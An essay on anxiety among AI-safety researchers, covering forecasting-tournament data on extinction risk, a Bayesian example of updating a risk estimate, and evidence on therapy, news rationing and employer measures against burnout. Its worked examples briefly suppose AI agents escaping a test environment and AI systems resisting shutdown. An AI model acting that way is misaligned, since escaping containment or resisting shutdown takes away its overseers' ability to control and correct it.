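By mid-2025, researchers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The most worried participants did no worse on these questions than the others, which is evidence against the idea that high risk estimates came from generally poor judgment. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

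On AI, the experts were more worried than the superforecasters, and their forecasts were more accurate. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The superforecasters in a newer panel have since moved towards the experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology as important as electricity. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

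This only weakly supports high estimates of extinction. The AI figures in the table come from four related benchmarks, and fast progress does not by itself show that people will lose control of AI. Other results from the tournament give some reason to doubt the higher estimates. Participants who were best at predicting what others would say gave lower estimates of every danger. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases, which may reflect a generally gloomy outlook or a reasoned view that governments handle all such dangers badly.

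The experts may also have been unusual. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One reader suggested that experts who join such a tournament are more open than their colleagues to unorthodox beliefs, which is plausible but untested.

Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected by the format, but did not know by how much. A researcher should therefore express his own estimate both ways and see whether he still believes it.

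Time will not quickly show whose estimate of extinction risk is right. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 30% and another at 1%, and each spreads the risk evenly over the years. The first gives humanity about a 95% chance of surviving any given decade, and the second gives it nearly 100%. Ten years without extinction would therefore be only slight evidence for the second estimate. How someone arrived at an estimate, and what makes them change it, are better evidence of their judgment than the number itself.

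### A jump from 30% to 60%

The researcher should start by writing down his estimate, the event it refers to, the deadline and his reasons. "30% doom" could mean extinction, a dictatorship or mass unemployment. A better entry would be "a 30% chance that by 2060 AI kills most people or leaves humanity permanently powerless, mainly because companies are racing and nobody can reliably control advanced systems". He should also record what would change his mind and how he has been sleeping.

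Suppose he then has a bad week and finds that 60% feels right. To check the change, he can convert both figures to odds. A probability of 30% is odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43, and 60% is odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Under Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

The ratio in brackets therefore has to be 1.5 ÷ 0.43, or 3.5. The week's evidence must have been 3.5 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. He can list the week's events and estimate a ratio for each, as in this invented example.

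| What happened that week | Chance if catastrophe is coming | Chance if it is not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents escaped from a company's test environment | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| A colleague resigned and published a warning | 55% | 50% | 1.1 |
| A funder rejected his grant application | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| He slept badly for four nights | 40% | 40% | 1 |

The escape has a low ratio because he already thought such an incident was likely that year, whether or not things end in catastrophe. If the events are independent, he can multiply their ratios to get 1.65. That raises his odds from 0.43 to 0.71, and his estimate from 30% to about 41%. The week's events were some evidence, but their combined ratio was less than half of what he needed.

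The figures in the table are guesses, and another researcher might reasonably give the escape a ratio of 2. But writing them down makes some mistakes easier to see. If he read three articles about the escape and treated each as fresh news, he would in effect multiply his odds by 1.5 three times, or by about 3.4 in total. That is enough to take him to 59%, so much of the jump could have come from counting one incident three times.

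He should also ask whether good news would have lowered his estimate. By his own figures, the escape alone raises his estimate from 30% to 39%, so a year without any such incident should lower it from 30% to about 10%. If his estimate rises after every bad week but stays the same during quiet ones, he is not treating the two kinds of evidence alike.

He could sometimes be justified in moving to 60% within a week. He might learn of something he would have expected in 70% of the futures that end in catastrophe and 20% of the others, such as AI systems at several companies resisting shutdown while governments abandoned testing. He might also find a mistake in his original reasoning, which can justify a large change without any news. In that case he should write out the mistake and check a few days later whether it still looks like one.

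A second estimate made later can also help. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler reported that the average of two guesses by the same person was more accurate than either guess alone, and that the benefit was larger when the guesses were three weeks apart. Averaging guesses from two different people helped more than averaging two from the same person.

### Scoring forecasts and finding critics

Someone who expects catastrophe can't score their estimate of extinction, but they can score forecasts about the coming year, such as whether a law will pass or a company will report a serious incident. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If someone gives an 80% chance to each of ten bad events and only four happen, their average score is 0.40,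 worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

A pattern like that would suggest that he expects bad news too often. Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, publishes experts' forecasts next to versions it has adjusted for their pessimism (*July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*, 2026). The researcher could adjust his own near-term forecasts in the same way once he has a few dozen results, because ten results depend too much on luck. He should also compare his score with that of someone who always predicts no change, since individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat that rule.

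His score would show whether fear is distorting his forecasts about things he can check. A good score would not prove his extinction estimate right, because the tournament found no link between scores and extinction estimates.

Other people can catch errors that a person misses alone. In the tournament, the median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Discussion helped much less. Few people changed their minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Participants later complained of hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week, and large teams of mostly anonymous people.

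The researcher will probably learn more from an hour with someone who knows the subject and disagrees with him. A friend who says everything will be fine is little help if she has never read the arguments. He could ask an informed critic which step in his reasoning is weakest, and what each of them expects to happen in the next year that the other does not. They may find few differences, since the most and least worried participants in the tournament agreed about many short-term questions. In that case, he will know that they disagree about something more distant, such as whether people could regain control of AI after losing it.

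### Separating the estimate from the decision

Many choices are the same whether the probability of catastrophe is 30% or 60%. A researcher who would work on AI safety at either figure doesn't need to settle the number before going to work. For other choices, he can find the probability at which his decision would change.

Suppose a dollar saved in his pension is worth twice as much to him in retirement as a dollar spent now, but worth nothing if catastrophe comes first. At a 30% chance of catastrophe, the saved dollar is worth 0.7 × 2, or 1.4, so he should save. At 60% it is worth 0.8, so he should spend. The two options are equal at 50%. If he had acted on his first reaction to the bad week, he would have stopped saving, but at 41%, the estimate he reached by listing the evidence, he should continue.

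Keeping the estimate separate from the decision also protects the estimate from bias. Someone who wants to leave a dull job may favor a higher probability of catastrophe because it would justify quitting, and someone who wants children may favor a lower one. People who write the number down before thinking about the choice are less likely to adjust it to fit what they want.

Someone who expects catastrophe should postpone choices that he cannot undo. He might decide in advance to make none within a month of a shock, and to go ahead only if he still favours the choice after two estimates made on ordinary days. He can often find a reversible alternative. A student can ask for a leave of absence instead of withdrawing, and an employee can pause his pension payments for three months instead of emptying the account.

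Waiting can also close off options. A job offer may expire, and someone who wants children can more safely put off the decision for a few months than for ten years. If an option will disappear before the month is over, the person deciding can ask for an extension or, if that fails, choose whichever course would be easier to reverse.

A waiting period is the wrong safeguard for a plan that would hurt somebody, because neither a higher risk estimate nor a calm month makes the plan acceptable. A researcher who notices himself calculating whether the odds justify such a plan should tell someone that day.

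## Reducing strain: what individuals and employers can do

In a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), anxious people weigh the evidence for and against a frightening thought. The exercise works well when, for example, a woman decides a friend dislikes her because he hasn't answered a text. She remembers that he is travelling and rang last week, and she feels better.

The exercise may not help a researcher who has studied AI risk for years. Greenberg, whose team ran the 2026 survey of people in the field, told 80,000 Hours that such people have already considered the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. If a therapist asks them to consider it again, they will probably reach the same conclusion and may decide that the therapist hasn't understood them.

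The exercise can still help with the researcher's other beliefs. He may think taking Saturday off would be unforgivable, or that all his colleagues work harder than he does. A therapist can question both beliefs without arguing about AI.

### Accepting the danger and rationing the news

For the fear itself, Greenberg suggests accepting that a catastrophe is possible while still working to prevent it. He compares this to a patient who will probably die within a year but could improve her odds. Denying the illness might stop her from getting treatment. If she accepts that she may die, she can put her energy into the treatment.

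Greenberg also borrows a thought experiment from the psychologist David Burns, who asks people to imagine a dial that controls how much fear they feel. People who would resist a therapist's attempt to remove all their fear can often name a level they would prefer. Rodriguez, who thought constant fear was proportionate to the danger, realised she would turn the dial far down, though not to zero.

News is harder to handle because some people need it for their jobs. Greenberg gets one general news story a day, and suggests that people who work on AI choose a few reliable sources and ignore the rest. A friend of his who is afraid of flying checks the weather constantly before each trip. The friend flies often but stays afraid, because he has learned only that flying is safe when he checks. A researcher who checks AI news forty times a day may likewise come to feel that checking keeps him safe.

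The most closely related large trial suggests that taking a break from social media has a small benefit. In 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported that Americans paid to leave Facebook for four weeks scored about 0.09 standard deviations higher on wellbeing than people who stayed, but knew less about the news. Compulsive checkers might gain more than the average user, but the trial supports scheduling news reading rather than giving it up.

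Many people scroll because they need a rest, but it leaves them tense. Greenberg advises replacing scrolling with something that meets the same need, such as a walk or a phone call. People often replace it with useful work instead, and remain tired.

He has similar advice for people whose families find their views strange. A researcher can tell his sister that his job frightens him and that he is sleeping badly, and she can sympathise without agreeing about AI. Survey respondents who had tried therapy, medication, or talking to friends and family were especially likely to name these as the most helpful remedies. Their reports are useful, but some of them might have recovered anyway.

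For people who feel that nothing matters, Greenberg recommends behavioural activation, in which depressed people schedule activities they used to enjoy and do them without waiting to feel like it. This technique has better evidence than most of his advice. In 2016 David Richards and colleagues reported a trial with 440 depressed English adults in which behavioural activation worked about as well as CBT and cost less.

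### Therapy that does not dispute the threat

Acceptance and commitment therapy is a form of CBT based on the attitude Greenberg describes. Clients practise letting painful feelings come and go, treating a thought such as "it's too late" as a passing mental event, and acting on their values while the feelings remain. In *Acceptance and commitment therapy as an approach for working with climate distress* (2024), Williams and Samuel argue that the therapy suits distress about a real danger. They cite a review of 20 meta-analyses that found benefits for a range of mental and physical conditions, but their case for using it with climate distress is mostly theoretical.

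In a small trial of therapy for climate distress, Lindhe, Bengtsson and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 60 adults to either eight weeks of online CBT, with weekly messages from a therapist, or a waiting list. The course taught people to cope with their feelings and act on their values, so it had much in common with acceptance-based therapy. It explicitly did not question how serious climate change is.

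| Outcome after eight weeks | Difference in favour of therapy (d) |
|---|---|
| Depression | 0.87 |
| Climate distress | 0.79 |
| Quality of life | 0.79 |
| Stress | 0.76 |
| Anxiety, insomnia, alcohol use, environmental action | Not statistically significant |

These effects are large, but they probably overstate the therapy's benefit, because people on a waiting list know they aren't being treated yet and may put off helping themselves until they are. With 30 people per group, the trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.72 or larger, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit for anxiety or sleep.

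Lindhe, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress*, interviewed nine of the participants about a year after treatment. Many said they felt much the same about the climate but handled the feelings better. One had replaced "doomsday panic" with "a sober concern". Another had realised that feeling worse did not help the climate. The interviewer had helped write the course and been one of its therapists, and the nine had volunteered to talk, so disappointed participants may be missing.

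Few other trials exist. Cosh, Bartik and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining Resilience and Well-Being in the Era of Climate Change*, described the evidence on treatments for climate distress as scant. Fleck, Wasmus and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Training for Mental Health Promotion in Young People*, set out plans for a trial of acceptance-based training with 50 young people. Nobody appears to have run a trial for people who fear AI. Until someone does, a researcher looking for a therapist could reasonably ask before booking whether the therapist would try to talk them out of their beliefs about AI.

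Working on the danger may help too, though perhaps not at first. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* (Thompson, Curtin and colleagues, 2026) followed 241 young people in Britain for a year. After six months, the environmental activists and volunteers had better wellbeing but more climate distress than other participants who had started at the same level. After twelve months, they had less climate distress, and their advantage in wellbeing was about half as large. Participants chose whether to be active, so something else about the activists could explain the pattern. Still, if a new recruit to AI safety feels worse after six months, the work may not always affect them that way.

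### A peer programme and its eight extra hours

Therapy is expensive, and some people in the field turn to each other for support instead. Rethink Wellbeing, a non-profit that serves people in effective altruism, runs an eight-week online course called the CBT Lab. Groups of five or six meet weekly for 90 minutes with a trained volunteer, under a clinical psychologist's supervision. Including exercises, the course takes about five hours a week, and participants pay what they can. Staff have estimated that participants gain four to eight productive hours a week.

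Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* explains where the upper figure came from in 2024. Participants worked 2.7 more hours a week than before the course. They also rated themselves about 19% more productive while working, which the organisation converted into another 5.2 hours. Two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from participants' ratings of their own productivity, which may rise simply because they feel better.

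Of the 59 people who started, 8 dropped out and 3 did not complete the week-12 survey. If those 11 gained nothing, the average gain falls from 7.9 hours to 6.4. The conversion also implies that participants worked only about 27 hours a week. About a third of the programme's past participants were students. A researcher who already works sixty hours a week has much less room to add hours.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. People tend to join such a course when they are doing unusually badly, and many would improve over twelve weeks without it. In an evaluation of a group resilience course published by Mind, a British mental health charity, 30.1% of participants improved in wellbeing, but people on the waiting list improved by a similar amount. In its first-year update, Rethink Wellbeing said it aimed to run a randomised trial in 2024, but that year's evaluation instead compared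 participants with their earlier selves. Rethink Wellbeing says it has now replicated its results for three years running, but without a control group, each replication has the same bias.

According to the figures, most people finish the course and like it, which is reason enough to try it when therapy is unaffordable or has a long waiting list. But a funder can't use these figures to conclude that each place adds eight hours of research a week. The course takes about 40 hours. Participants would make up that time in five weeks if they gained eight hours a week, but would need 40 weeks if they gained only one.

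### What employers and funders can change

Most employers who want to help offer programmes for individuals, such as a meditation app or a class on stress. Fleming, in *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (2024), used a survey of 46,336 British workers in 233 organisations to compare those who used such programmes with those who did not. Those who used them were no better off on several measures of wellbeing.

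People answered the survey only once, which could hide a real benefit. Suppose workers who sign up for an app start at 60 on a wellbeing scale while their colleagues are at 65, and the app raises their scores by five points. A survey taken afterwards would find everyone at 65, and the app would look useless. According to What Works Wellbeing's *Mental health interventions at work*, Fleming tried to correct for this by matching each participant with a similar colleague at the same organisation. But he could match people only on what the survey had recorded, which didn't include how participants felt before they signed up.

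Randomised trials have had more favourable results. *Road to resilience* pooled 11 trials of resilience training and found an average effect of 0.44 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.64). Both results could be right, because trials test well-run courses on people who have agreed to take part, while Fleming studied whatever employers provided. A course can also teach coping skills without making an overloaded job pleasant.

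Among doctors, changing working conditions seems to reduce burnout more than training individuals does. In 2017 Maria Panagioti and colleagues pooled controlled studies covering 1,550 doctors. Measures aimed at individuals, such as mindfulness courses, reduced burnout by 0.18 standard deviations. Organisational measures, such as lighter workloads and different shifts, reduced it by 0.45. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but hospitals that agree to reorganise shifts may differ in other ways from those that offer a course. NICE, which issues health guidance in England, tells employers not to replace organisational measures with individual ones, according to *Estimating effects of individual level workplace mental wellbeing interventions* (2023), an earlier version of Fleming's study.

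Shorter hours are the most direct change. In a British trial of the four-day week, 71% of employees reported less burnout and 56 of 61 organisations kept the arrangement, according to SUE Behavioural Design, a consultancy. That trial had no control group. In 2025 Wen Fan and colleagues compared 141 organisations in six countries that had cut hours but not pay with 12 that had not cut hours. Burnout fell more in the organisations that had cut hours. The organisations had volunteered, so the result may not hold for an employer who is forced to cut hours.

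An AI safety group that can't spare a day could limit how many projects each person has. SUE Behavioural Design suggests putting one named person in charge of the limit, and deciding what to drop whenever new work arrives. A manager who adds an urgent evaluation to someone's list would have to say which report can wait.

Holidays help for a while. In 2009 Jessica de Bloom and colleagues found that most of the benefit faded within a few weeks of returning to work. A newer meta-analysis by Ryan Grant and colleagues found that the benefit lasted longer, particularly for people who stopped thinking about their jobs while away. An employer who gives staff two weeks off but expects them to answer messages is probably wasting much of the money spent on that leave.

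Contract length may matter a great deal in this field, where many fellowships last only a few months. In 2016, Tae Jun Kim and Olaf von dem Knesebeck pooled studies that followed workers over time and found that people who felt insecure in their jobs had about 1.3 times the odds of later depressive symptoms. No one has tested whether longer grants protect AI researchers, but they would reduce the share of time spent on applications. A three-week application takes up 18% of a four-month grant and 6% of a twelve-month one.

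Short grants let funders stop paying for work that isn't going well, but they could keep most of that protection with a twelve-month grant and a review at six months. If they can't afford this for everyone, they could choose at random which qualified applicants get the longer grants and compare burnout in the two groups. With about 63 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. At the very least, they could tell people two months before their money runs out whether it will continue.

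Employers can change norms without spending money, but people at the top have to change first. Greenberg said that people in the field can come to believe that they earn respect by working hardest, and then keep competing after the extra work stops earning admiration. A director who recommends rest but sends messages at midnight on Saturday will teach her staff to work on Saturdays. She could schedule the messages for Monday and stop praising people for long hours. No trial shows how much this would help, but the downside seems small.

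### A four-month grant and a news habit

A hypothetical researcher is three weeks into a four-month grant, and his next application is due in week ten. He opens AI news before he gets out of bed, checks it about forty times a day, and reads it again at one in the morning. He isn't severely depressed and has no thoughts of suicide. Someone with either should see a doctor before trying anything below.

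The table lists his options roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Step | Cost | Evidence | It has failed by week eight if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read AI news in two 20-minute slots a day and charge the phone outside the bedroom | Nothing | One large trial of a related measure, with a small benefit | He still checks outside the slots on most days |
| Ask the funder when it will decide, and whether it would consider a longer grant | One email | Studies linking insecurity to later depression, but no trials | He has no date and still dreads the money running out |
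| Stop work at seven and spend one day a week on something else, with company | Some working hours | Studies of shorter hours, mostly not randomised | He spends the free day thinking about AI |
| Take an online course of CBT for insomnia | A few hours and perhaps a fee | Strong, from many randomised trials | He is still tired on most mornings |
| See a therapist who won't dispute the danger | An hour a week, and often a large fee | Strong for anxiety and depression, thin for fear of a real catastrophe | His anxiety score has fallen by less than four points |
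| Join a peer group | About 40 hours | Before-and-after comparisons only | He has stopped doing the exercises or feels no better |

He should start the first three steps this week. If the therapist has a waiting list, he should book now, because he can cancel later. He won't know which change helped if he makes them all at once, but recovery matters more. The insomnia course is worth adding if he still lies awake after two weeks without the phone. The peer group comes last because 40 hours is a lot to take from a short grant for an uncertain benefit.

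Before trying to reduce the strain, a person should record how often they check the news, how long they sleep, how many hours of concentrated work they do, and their score on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire. They can then compare two ordinary weeks at the beginning with two at the end, so that one bad day doesn't skew the comparison. A fall of about four points on the GAD-7 is usually large enough for a patient to notice.

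How the plan failed can help him choose what to try next. If he has stopped checking the news but feels just as bad, the checking was probably a symptom of his distress. If he improves until the application is due and then relapses, a longer contract may help him more than another technique. If nothing has improved after two months, he should see a doctor, if he hasn't already, and consider whether a different job would suit him better, rather than spend another two months trying harder at the same plan.

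### Whether calmer people would do less

Some researchers will reject these measures because they think anxiety keeps them working. Greenberg concedes that harsh self-criticism often gets results, but with serious psychological harm. Williams and Samuel acknowledge that therapists face a similar dilemma, because if distress drives people to act on climate change, relieving it might weaken their motive.

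The trial by Lindhe and colleagues is the most direct test of whether therapy reduces action, and people who had the therapy did not do significantly less for the environment than people on the waiting list. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss or gain in effort. Even if the two groups had scored exactly the same, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about −0.5 to +0.5. Rethink Wellbeing's participants reported working more as they felt better, but this is only mildly reassuring because there was no control group.

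Long hours also produce less than they seem to. In 2015 the economist John Pencavel analysed records of British munitions workers in the First World War. Beyond about 50 hours a week, each extra hour added less output than the one before, and people who worked 70 hours produced little more than people who worked 56. Research is different from factory work, but it seems unlikely that tiredness would harm it any less.

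The objection is strongest for someone who thinks the next two years will decide everything. A researcher who works 65 hours a week for 48 weeks a year and quits after two years puts in 6,240 hours. At 45 hours a week he would need almost three years to match that, and the third year may come too late. But the longer weeks help only if he is right about the deadline, stays well for the full two years, and gets useful work out of the extra hours. He can check whether the extra hours are useful by working 50 hours a week for a month and comparing what he finishes with what he finishes at 65.

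Some people will still work less once they are calmer. For example, a man who worked every Sunday out of guilt may decide to spend Sundays with his daughter, and the field will lose those hours. Therapists can't guarantee that this won't happen.
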